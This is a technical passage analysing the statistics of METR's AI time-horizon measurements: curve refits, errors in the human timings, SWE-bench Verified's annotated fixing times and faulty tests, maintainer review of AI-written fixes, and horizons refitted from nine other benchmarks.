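METR's horizons depend on two simplifying assumptions: that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI systems by the same amount, and that the recorded human times are exact. METR publishes its results for individual tasks, so other researchers have refit the curves without these assumptions. The refits mostly leave the doubling times about the same but change the horizons themselves a good deal.

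### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian tested the first assumption on the 228 tasks of METR's January suite and 26 AI models. In METR's formula, a task's difficulty is simply log₂ t. They replaced it with a function f that can bend to follow the data:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β f(log₂ t))))

Here α is the model's ability and β is a slope shared by all the models. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of shorter pieces, and it can never fall. If METR's assumption held exactly, f would be a straight line.

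A second version of the analysis uses item response theory more fully. Each task has its own difficulty, inferred from how all the models did on it, and f predicts only the average difficulty for tasks of a given length. This version also accounts for one model's repeated attempts at the same task tending to have the same result. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

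The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check whether the bend merely fit noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures, though for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

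The ability scores α track progress without converting anything into minutes. After rescaling, they match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than the spline-based horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability, with minutes as approximate labels. This supports the trend, because it means the flat stretch did not create the steady rise.

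The labels could be wrong again for tasks longer than 30 hours, which the January suite doesn't include. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the straight line, and they warn that checks on a straight-line fit would miss a bend. If difficulty rises only slowly between 30 and 200 hours, the range of METR's newest tasks, a modest gain in ability would produce a very large jump in the horizon.

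The same could happen in a dataset of mostly 2- to 30-minute tasks. Its success curve would be shallow, so a small improvement would move the 50% point a long way, and its doubling time could look short for that reason alone.

### Other curves for the strongest models

In its March note, METR fitted 11 alternative curves to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon was then the longest. Reasonable choices changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The horizons of most other models changed less.

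Most of the alternatives shorten the 50% horizons of recent models. METR's standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures on them flatten the whole curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

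The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so growth looked slightly faster than it was.

Using the same slope for all models, as Nguyen and Fithian also do, gave the best predictions for task families left out of the fit. With this fit, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is a little over eight hours.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss refitted the January data with another item response model. He found a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which matches METR's estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. However, a steady exponential fitted the data no better than three other curves, including one in which growth keeps accelerating. The accelerating curve reaches a one-month horizon ten months earlier than the steady exponential.

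Analysts disagree far more about 80% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original figure was 15 minutes. Moss gets 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than one minute for a randomly chosen task, because unusually hard tasks pull the average success rate down. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems, and suspected that Moss's model had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. 80% horizons are a poor basis for comparing datasets when analysts disagree this much about a single one.

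### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In 2025 the longest horizons rose from about one hour to more than four. METR's first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, as the forum writer shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025). The fitted curve gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, although it passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. It passed none of the six tasks between two and four hours long, most of which were cybersecurity contests.

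With 14 tasks, one extra success raises the pass rate by 7 percentage points. At a slope of 0.6, that would add about half a doubling to the horizon, making it 40% longer, if only those tasks counted. The rest of the suite reduces the effect. Even so, half a doubling matters over a short period. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its horizon on the first suite was 2.4 doublings longer. Subtracting half a doubling lengthens the doubling time over that period from 3.8 months to almost five. The horizon had doubled about 13 times since GPT-2, so half a doubling changes the doubling time over that longer period by only 4%.

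shash42 also noted that METR had published descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without meaning to raise its horizon. METR's later comparison of public and private tasks gives only partial reassurance, since a developer can train on a topic without having seen the task itself.

A more basic objection was that the horizon adds little to an ordinary score, since shash42 could reproduce the exponential trend using only each model's overall success rate, the list of task lengths and a fixed slope. One commenter gave overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that progress had been modest, although Opus 4.5's horizon was about three times o3's.

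These small steps in score correspond to large steps in horizon because METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which is almost 17 doublings. If tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 points to the overall score, close to the 5-point difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. A METR employee gave much the same explanation in reply and showed that a different success curve still produced exponential growth. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of nearby lengths and found wider intervals but a similar trend.

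The exponential comes from steadily rising scores on tasks whose lengths are spread over a logarithmic scale, not from the choice of curve. Converting scores into human time still helps compare datasets, because a gain of 5 points can mean a different change in horizon on each one. On a benchmark whose tasks span only five doublings, for example, doubling the horizon would add about 20 points. But any errors in the human times carry over into the horizons.

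### Errors in the human times

METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths a researcher or expert estimated without a usable timing are within a factor of four.

Even random errors of this size can bias the horizons of the strongest models. Many of the longest recorded times will be too high by chance, so the long end of the scale is probably stretched. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%. METR also added noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 changed little.

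The correction affects only the newest models, so it lowers the estimate of recent growth. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, about a year apart, the task horizon grows 7.6-fold with the correction and 12-fold without it. The correction raises the doubling time from a little under three and a half months to about four.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalysed the whole trend to account for uncertainty in the human times. METR treats each task's average time as known, whether it comes from several people, one person or an estimate. Including the uncertainty in the calculation of the horizons and the doubling time made the horizons' intervals 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

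One variation counted failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages times, and this raised horizons by 28 to 47%. For Opus 4.6, an increase that large would cancel most of METR's 36% noise correction. At a doubling time of four months, the increase equals about six to ten weeks of progress.

The reanalysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger testers to the harder tasks. Doing so would be natural, since a beginner may never finish a difficult security task, but it would make the longest tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. Growth in horizons would then look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

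The definition of the horizon can also account for human failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining it as the length of the longest tasks on which an AI model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period.

Much of the difference could come from how the new horizon is defined, which is the point where the AI's success curve crosses the human one. If the two curves have similar slopes, a small shift in one moves the crossing point a long way. With both slopes fixed, each doubling of the 50% horizon moves the crossing point by β/(β − βₕ) doublings, where β is the slope of the AI curve and βₕ is the slope of the human curve. A human slope about 70% as steep as the AI's would turn a doubling time of 6.8 months into roughly 1.9. The faster figure does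 not necessarily mean that AI systems are improving faster, and it should not be compared with doubling times for a fixed success rate.

### How timing errors change level and speed

A simple model shows when a dataset's human times can distort its doubling time. Suppose that recorded and true times are related by

recorded time = c × (true time)^k

with both in minutes. If k is 1, every time is wrong by the same factor c. If k is below 1, recorded times grow too slowly as tasks get longer, and if it is above 1, they grow too fast. Taking logarithms gives

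log₂(recorded time) = log₂ c + k × log₂(true time)

When a model's true horizon doubles, the last term rises by k, so the recorded horizon doubles k times. The recorded doubling time is therefore the true doubling time divided by k, whatever the value of c.

In the following example, the true horizon doubles every four months, growing from one hour to eight hours in a year.

| Human times | Horizon at the start | A year later | Doublings | Doubling time |
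|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 h | 8 h | 3 | 4 months |
| c = 3, k = 1 | 3 h | 24 h | 3 | 4 months |
| c = 1, k = 0.8 | 26 min | 2 h 20 min | 2.4 | 5 months |
| c = 1, k = 1.25 | 2 h 47 min | 37 h | 3.75 | 3.2 months |

With c = 3, models appear to reach every horizon about six months early, but the pace is right.

The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test would give a k below 1. If the people METR timed on 16-hour tasks were twice as fast, relative to an ordinary professional, as those it timed on 15-minute tasks, the six doublings between the recorded times would be seven for an ordinary professional. k would then be 6/7, or 0.86, and a measured doubling time of four months would be about 3.4 months after correction.

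The same error has a larger effect in a dataset with a narrow range of task lengths. If the recorded times span only two doublings, say from 15 minutes to an hour, the true span is three doublings. Then k is 0.67, and a measured doubling time of four months would really be 2.7 months.

The success curve offers a partial check. Stretching the time scale by k also divides the slope β by k, so the ratio of slope to doubling time stays the same. That ratio is the rate at which the log-odds of success on a fixed task rise, and it does not depend on how long the task takes a person. For example, one dataset might have a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months, and another a slope of 0.3 and a doubling time of two months. On both, a model's chance of passing a given task would rise from 50% to about 86% in a year, even though the horizon doubles twice as fast on the second. The check is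 only partial because random errors in the human times also flatten the slope.

### Which differences could be artefacts

The human times alone could make horizons differ twofold or threefold between two sets of similar tasks. The gap could be larger if one dataset timed newcomers and the other timed maintainers, who were 5 to 18 times faster on METR's few internal issues. Even that larger gap would not account for the horizons METR reports for operating a computer by sight, which are 40 to 100 times shorter.

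Differences in doubling time are harder to attribute to timing errors when task lengths cover a wide range. The range from one minute to 16 hours is about ten doublings. For timing errors alone to turn a true doubling time of four months into eight, k would have to be 0.5, and the recorded times for the longest tasks would have to be about 30 times too short relative to those for the shortest. Reanalyses of METR's timings have found no sign of an error that large. A difference of 20 or 25% could more easily come from how the horizons are measured. METR's change of suite alone shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

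When a benchmark's tasks are all of similar length, a twofold difference in speed could easily be an artefact, particularly if the benchmark covers only a few models or most of its tasks lie in the flat stretch. Many benchmarks outside METR's suite also have less reliable data. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats any single benchmark's result as fairly noisy and puts more weight on the pattern across all of them.

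## Repository issues with annotated fixing times

When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 500 repository issues in SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with about every seven months on METR's own tasks. Most of the gap may come from differences between the annotators' estimates of fixing times and the time contractors need.

### Where the issues and their times come from

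The original SWE-bench (2023) collected issues that developers had already resolved in 12 Python projects on GitHub. One issue reports that a function in the mathematics package SymPy crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x−1). The AI agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the files to fix the problem.

An agent succeeds only if its fix passes every hidden test. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the original repair, so they detect fixes that break something else.

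Many issues in the original dataset were too vague to solve, or had tests that rejected good solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original issues, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI dropped an issue if any reviewer saw a serious problem, which removed 68%. The reviewers also estimated how long an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code would need to decide on a fix and write it.

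| Annotated time | Tasks | Share | Average lines changed in the original fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 15 minutes | 196 | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
| over 4 hours | 3 | under 1% | – |

The line counts come from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a study by Brand and Denain (2025) for the research group Epoch AI. They also report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and that nearly half come from the web framework Django.

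Issues clear enough for a program to grade are usually small. OpenAI kept as many of the longer issues as it could, but only 9% of the final set should take more than an hour, compared with 22% of the original collection.

### A doubling time of 70 days

For their replication, Kwa and colleagues took the results of six models from SWE-bench's public results. They gave every task in a band the same length, the geometric mean of the band's two ends: 3.9 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours. (The 3.9 implies a lower limit of one minute.) Then they fitted success curves as usual. The 50% horizons were:

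| Model | SWE-bench Verified | METR's own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 1.2 min | 8.6 min |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 0.8 min | 6.4 min |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 6.0 min | 9.2 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 5.9 min | 18 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 17 min | 29 min |
| o1 (December 2024) | 51 min | 39 min |

Comparing doubling times of 70 days and seven months exaggerates the gap, because the seven-month figure covers growth since 2019, and horizons on METR's tasks grew faster in 2024. For 2024 models alone, the later version of the paper gives a doubling time of 143 days on METR's tasks (the first version gave 104). A straight line through the six models in the table gives 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and about 155 on METR's tasks, so horizons grew roughly twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified. The difference may be smaller, since METR later found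 doubling times of 109 and 89 days on its two suites for models released since 2024, though those estimates cover data through the end of 2025.

The two weakest models had horizons of about a minute on SWE-bench Verified, seven or eight times shorter than on METR's tasks, while o1's horizon was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified. The one-minute horizons are extrapolations, because METR assigned every issue a longer time than that. But without those two models, the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified is still about 70 days, compared with 113 days on METR's tasks.

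### Do annotators underestimate the easy issues?

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the annotated times are too short for the easiest issues. They had contractors fix four issues from the under-15-minute band, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes METR had assigned. Two issues from the one-to-four-hour band took 132 minutes on average, close to the assigned 120.

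An error that shrinks as tasks get longer stretches the time scale (a k above 1) and makes the measured doubling time too short. From the easiest band to the one-to-four-hour band, the assigned times rise by 4.9 doublings but the contractors' times rise by only 2.0, which gives a k of about 2.5. A k of 2.0 would be enough to turn 143 days into 70, so this error alone could more than explain the gap. With a k of 2.5, the 70 days become about 170 days in contractor time.

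Brand and Denain point out that six issues are very few to base this on. Dropping the slowest of the four easy fixes lowers k to 2.0, and dropping the fastest raises it to 3.7. It's fairly safe to conclude that the scale is stretched, since three of the four "under 15 minutes" issues took contractors longer than that, but the amount of stretch is much less certain.

METR's conversion of the annotations into minutes may widen the gaps between the time bands further. The annotators said only that an issue would take less than 15 minutes, and METR converted this to 3.9 minutes. If a typical issue in that band takes eight minutes instead, the bands are closer together and the doubling time rises from 70 days to somewhere between 90 and 110.

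### Reading the code takes time too

The annotators' estimates may be correct for the engineer they had in mind. Contractors also have to learn the code, which probably takes about as long for a short repair as for a long one.

METR's test on its own code repository, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, fits this well. The extra time varied much less than the ratio. Contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainers on each of the four issues, whether the maintainer had taken five minutes or 20. On SWE-bench Verified the extra time should be shorter, because the imagined engineer doesn't know the code as well as a maintainer does. Adding 30 minutes to the assigned times of 3.9 and 120 minutes gives 34 and 150, close to the contractors' actual averages of 33 and 132. The implied k is 2.3.

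On this view, the 70-day doubling time applies to engineers who already know the codebase. Measured in their working time, the length of the repairs that AI could handle might have doubled about every 70 days in 2024. That pace could not last long, because half an hour of reading hardly matters on a long task, so the doubling time is nearly the same whether or not the reading is counted.

It isn't obvious which of the two suits AI models better. Contractors on METR's repository often had to look up tools and techniques. The models didn't need to look up the tools but had difficulty working within the larger codebase, so they avoid only part of a newcomer's extra work.

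### Other possible causes

Better scaffolds probably explain some of the growth. Teams that submit results to SWE-bench choose their own scaffolds, whereas METR ran most models on its own tasks with the same one. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Brand and Denain report that a change of scaffold raised GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 33%. With a slope of 0.6, that gain corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, or 70 days of progress at the measured rate.

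The shortage of tasks longer than an hour does little to explain the short doubling time. It mainly affects o1, the only one of the six models with a horizon near an hour, and the doubling time is still about 80 days without o1.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes probably does not explain the difference between the two doubling times either, even though METR assigned 91% of the issues a length within it. The same models were crossing it on METR's tasks in the same year, so it should have shortened both doubling times. The stretch is also measured in METR's task times, which come mostly from timing contractors. If contractors need 33 minutes for the easiest issues, most of SWE-bench Verified lies beyond the stretch.

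Leaked solutions could have made growth look faster only if later models had memorized more of them than earlier models had. All the issues date from before October 2023, and half are from 2020 or earlier, so the training data of all six models could have included many of them. No one has measured how much each model memorized.

The lead had mostly gone by the end of 2025, which counts against the remaining explanation, that models really did improve faster at fixing bugs in well-known Python projects than at METR's more varied tasks. If they had, the lead should have lasted, because developers kept training models on this kind of work.

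### Slower growth in 2025

In a March study of 95 of the issues, METR (2026) calculated horizons for newer models from runs by Epoch AI. It calculated them once using the hidden tests to determine success and once using the judgement of project maintainers. The last column below shows the same models' horizons on METR's first suite.

| Model | SWE-bench, hidden tests | SWE-bench, maintainers | METR's own tasks |
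|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4 min | 2 min | 18 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 31 min | 6 min | 56 min |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 35 min | 4 min | 86 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 39 min | 2 min | 138 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 50 min | 8 min | 122 min |

Across the five models, the horizon doubles about every 130 days on SWE-bench Verified, when scored with the hidden tests, and every 157 days on METR's tasks. The SWE-bench Verified horizon grew faster than the METR horizon in 2024 but slower in 2025. Most of its gain came before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over the next seven months it grew only 1.6-fold, while the METR horizon more than doubled.

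These results also give a rough check on the stretched time scale. A k of 2 should halve the slope of the success curves, from METR's usual 0.6 to about 0.3. If the 95 issues have the same mix of bands as the full set, the models' scores and horizons imply a slope of about 0.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between 0.4 and 0.6 for the other four. So the stretch may be smaller than the contractors' times suggest, in which case scaffolds or real progress would explain more of the 2024 growth. But with only 95 issues, the slopes are too uncertain to rule out a k of 2.

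### Faulty tests and memorised answers

The tests probably explain much of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 issues that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each issue, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82). In one case, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. Other tests check for fixes to bugs that the description leaves out.

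Those 82 issues are 16% of the dataset, well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025. A flawless programmer who had never seen the original repairs might score only about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so there was little room left to improve without having seen those repairs. In the fitted curves, a faulty issue looks like a task too hard for any model, which lowers the strongest models' estimated horizons the most.

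Memorised answers, by contrast, raise scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the issues. All three could reproduce parts of the original repairs or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a repair, including line numbers, from the issue's identification number alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 issues that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those issues make up 6% of the dataset, which is as much as the best score rose in the half-year.

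OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. Nobody can correct a model's score for the two errors without knowing what the model has memorized, so we would learn very little from extending the horizon curve to 2026 models.

### Fixes that maintainers would reject

Even a sound test checks only what the code does. A maintainer also cares whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other parts of the project alone. For its March study, METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written fixes as they would review any contribution. It also included 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each fix.

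The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the hidden tests. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

Horizons are much shorter when success depends on maintainers' approval rather than hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's falls from about 50 minutes to about 8. The lower figure is probably too low, because METR does not describe adjusting this calculation for the human fixes that maintainers rejected. If the horizon is set at a success rate of 34%, half the human acceptance rate, then with a slope of 0.6 it is about 17 minutes, still only a third of the original figure.

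The agents had one attempt each and could not respond to criticism, as a human contributor normally would. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections as a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better instructions would prevent many of them. The lower figure is relevant to someone who wants to merge an agent's first attempt without reading it.

It is unclear whether models improve more slowly under maintainer review than on tests. Acceptance rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4 points, well within the margin of error, among models that were the best at their release. The horizon estimates are even noisier. GPT-5's horizon under maintainer review is two minutes, no better than that of a model 14 months older, partly because GPT-5 wrote worse code than the Anthropic models. METR's 95% interval for the difference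 in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, which is too wide to be useful.

METR also scores its tasks automatically, so those horizons might be shorter too if human reviewers judged the work. The drop from 50 minutes to 8 reflects a change in the standard of success, so it provides little evidence about whether SWE-bench Verified is harder or easier than METR's suite.

### Can newer benchmarks replace it?

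OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects, including business software whose code is not public. The tested models solved fewer than 45%. OpenAI found some memorised material in this dataset too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The tasks are also longer and may take a professional "hours to days". That range is too wide to plot a success curve, which needs a time for each task.

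To address the problem that maintainers exposed, the software company Cognition has maintainers of open-source projects write the grading criteria for its benchmark series, FrontierCode. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports a best score of 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Version 2.0 also separates models better than version 1.1. Six models that scored between 47% and 55% on the older version score between 24% and 46% on the new one.

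Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* advertises 40 hours of effort per task, which is the time spent building each task rather than solving it. Solving it could take far less. For version 2.0, Cognition describes task size by the amount of code, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

Line counts are a poor measure of how long a task takes. On SWE-bench Verified, the average fix grows from 5 lines in the easiest band to 50 in the one-to-four-hour band. A task with 89% more lines would take about 2.6 times as long based on the annotated times, but only 1.5 times as long based on the contractors' times. A curve based on line counts would leave k as uncertain as the old curve did.

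*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long software tasks, and the best agents solve fewer than 30% of them. It measures length by the number of tokens (word fragments) that agents process, which averages 27 million per attempt. That number could fall as agents become more efficient, even though the task stays the same for a person. A horizon estimated from only 20 tasks would also be very imprecise.

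Someone could fit a curve to SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode by timing people on a sample of their tasks. Timing three people on each of 100 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, about as much as METR recorded for its whole first suite. Having annotators estimate the times would take less work, but they would need to use narrower bands than "under 15 minutes" and cover enough of both short and long tasks to estimate k.

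## Nine existing benchmarks refitted as horizons

METR's own tasks and SWE-bench Verified consist mostly of coding, so neither can show whether AI improves unusually fast at software. In July 2025 METR compared nine benchmarks, six of them from outside software. It ran no new experiments, because calculating a horizon requires only the human task lengths and each model's success rates. METR picked benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and human times it could at least estimate.

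### Fitting a curve to published scores

Multiple-choice tests need a change to the success curve, since a model can guess the right answer. The curve becomes

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where c is the chance of a lucky guess. METR sets c to zero for free-form answers, to 1/n for questions with n options, and to 1/1000 for the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On a four-option test, a model should score 62.5% on questions exactly as long as its 50% horizon, since it works out half the answers and guesses a quarter of the rest.

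METR also increases its length estimates for tasks that people often fail. The adjusted length is the expected total working time if people tried the task one after another until someone succeeded. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, this equals the average time divided by the success rate. METR makes this correction for three of the benchmarks but not for its own suite, where testers often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. It notes that this difference may make the horizons on its own suite look short by comparison.

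Some benchmarks have results for each task or for groups of tasks. For example, LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, has separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems. For such benchmarks, METR fits both the horizon and the slope by maximum likelihood, much as in its original paper.

If only an overall percentage is available, many combinations of horizon and slope fit it equally well. METR therefore fixes the slope, β, at 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and finds the horizon at which the curve's average prediction across all the task lengths equals the published score.

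This shortcut can give badly wrong horizons if the slope is not 0.6. OSWorld, for example, is a benchmark of 369 everyday computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. The computer science students who tried the tasks for *OSWorld* (2024) took a median of 112 seconds and completed 72% of them, so the adjusted median is 155 seconds. If, for simplicity, every task is assumed to take 155 seconds, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 12 seconds for a model that scores 10% and 97 seconds for one that scores 40%, a difference of three doublings. A slope of 0.3 gives horizons of 1 second and 61 seconds, a difference of six doublings, so the same rise in scores would imply a doubling time half as long. The error is largest for scores far from 50%, and METR recommends the shortcut only where nothing better is possible.

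On METR's own suite, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%. That was an easy test, because 0.6 is the right average slope for that suite.

METR drops a benchmark if the slope β is below 0.25 for more than half the models. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%, compared with 82% at 0.6. The 80% horizon would be almost 50 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and a small change in score would shift both horizons a lot.

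### Similar growth at very different levels

The horizons below are for the best models in the first half of 2025. Each range in the table covers a group of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Source of human times | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | software and research | mostly timed professionals | about 100 min | about 4 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | bug fixes | annotated times | 30–200 min | 2–6 months |
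| LiveCodeBench | programming contests | one author's rule of thumb | 50–200 min | 2–6 months |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | two experts' time annotations per question | 50–200 min | 2–6 months |
| MATH | contest mathematics | one author, timed on a sample | 50–200 min | 2–6 months |
| Mock AIME | harder contest mathematics | exam time divided among the questions | 50–200 min | about 3 months |
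| OSWorld | computer use from screenshots | timed students | 40–100 times shorter than software | similar to software |
| WebArena | tasks on websites | recorded human attempts | 40–100 times shorter than software | similar to software |
| Tesla self-driving | driving without intervention | distance at assumed speeds | roughly as long as software | about 20 months |

METR's suite is in the middle of the software and reasoning group in both horizon length and growth rate. Computer-use horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter, which puts them at one to two and a half minutes. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take a little under two years at four months each, so METR describes computer use as about two years behind. None of the nine trends is clearly slower than exponential.

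Many of the horizons are longer than any task in their benchmark. METR estimates that LiveCodeBench problems take between 4 and 80 minutes, so a horizon of 200 minutes there is an extrapolation, and its length is doubtful. The doubling times depend much less on extrapolation, because METR calculates them from the period when the trend line was within the range of the benchmark's task lengths.

For driving, METR used the distance that Tesla's self-driving software covers between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over or the software switches itself off. Tesla owners and tracking apps report these distances to a public website. METR converted them to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements come at a constant average rate, the 50% horizon is the average time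 between them multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69.

A doubling time of 20 months means growth of about 1.5-fold a year, compared with eightfold for a doubling time of four months. Tesla's trend is by far the slowest of the nine and the only one based on everyday use rather than a benchmark. But METR thinks Tesla is probably well behind its competitor Waymo, which does not publish comparable data. Owners may also switch the software on only where they expect it to work. And driving software is a different kind of AI system from the language models in the other rows, so its slow progress is weak evidence of how fast language models would improve at other practical work.

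### Why video length does not work

METR also tried Video-MME, which has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about videos lasting from 11 seconds to an hour, using each video's length as the human time. The results failed METR's slope test. In *Video-MME* (2024), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on short videos, which average 81 seconds, and 67.4% on long ones, which average 41 minutes. After correcting for lucky guesses, that drop over five doublings of video length corresponds to a slope of about 0.18.

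The curve is so flat that the estimated horizon varies widely with the definition used. METR extrapolates that the model's score would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. If the horizon is instead defined as the video length at which the model could answer half the questions correctly without guessing, the estimate from the same two scores is about two hours.

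Length may matter even less than these scores suggest, because long videos in the set have more questions that require reasoning. Many models also process a fixed number of frames per video, so they process fewer frames per minute of a long video.

Irrelevant footage in long videos does not seem to explain the shallow slope. To test this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed for each answer. Doubling the length of those segments lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. Annotators for *Video-MME* found that a typical question needs 26 seconds of footage in short videos and about 15 minutes in long ones. This is again a difference of five doublings, so counting only the relevant footage would not make the slope steeper.

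METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps to answer as one about a short video. A person can also skip to the relevant part, so a video's length isn't a good measure of how long a person takes to answer. *EgoSchema* (2023), which compared several video datasets, found only a weak correlation between the length of a clip and how much footage is needed to answer a question about it.

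Later benchmarks suggest that the effect of length depends on the question. In *DataVista* (2026), GPT-4o scored between 55% and 58% on videos of every length, while GPT-5's score fell from about 68% to 59% on videos over nine minutes. Subtitles removed most of GPT-5's drop. But in *Moment-Video* (2026), where the evidence is on screen only briefly, the model Seed-2.0-Pro scored over 41% on videos under 20 seconds and less than 5% on videos over three minutes. The set has few long videos, so the size of that drop is uncertain, but finding one brief event plausibly gets harder as the video gets longer.

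METR found a similarly weak link between success and the price of freelance coding jobs, and advises against using either proxy to measure a model's ability.

### One author's estimates

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, supplied the human times for three of the nine benchmarks. For MATH, Kwa attempted 28 timed questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa used typical times from practising for job interviews: 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one.

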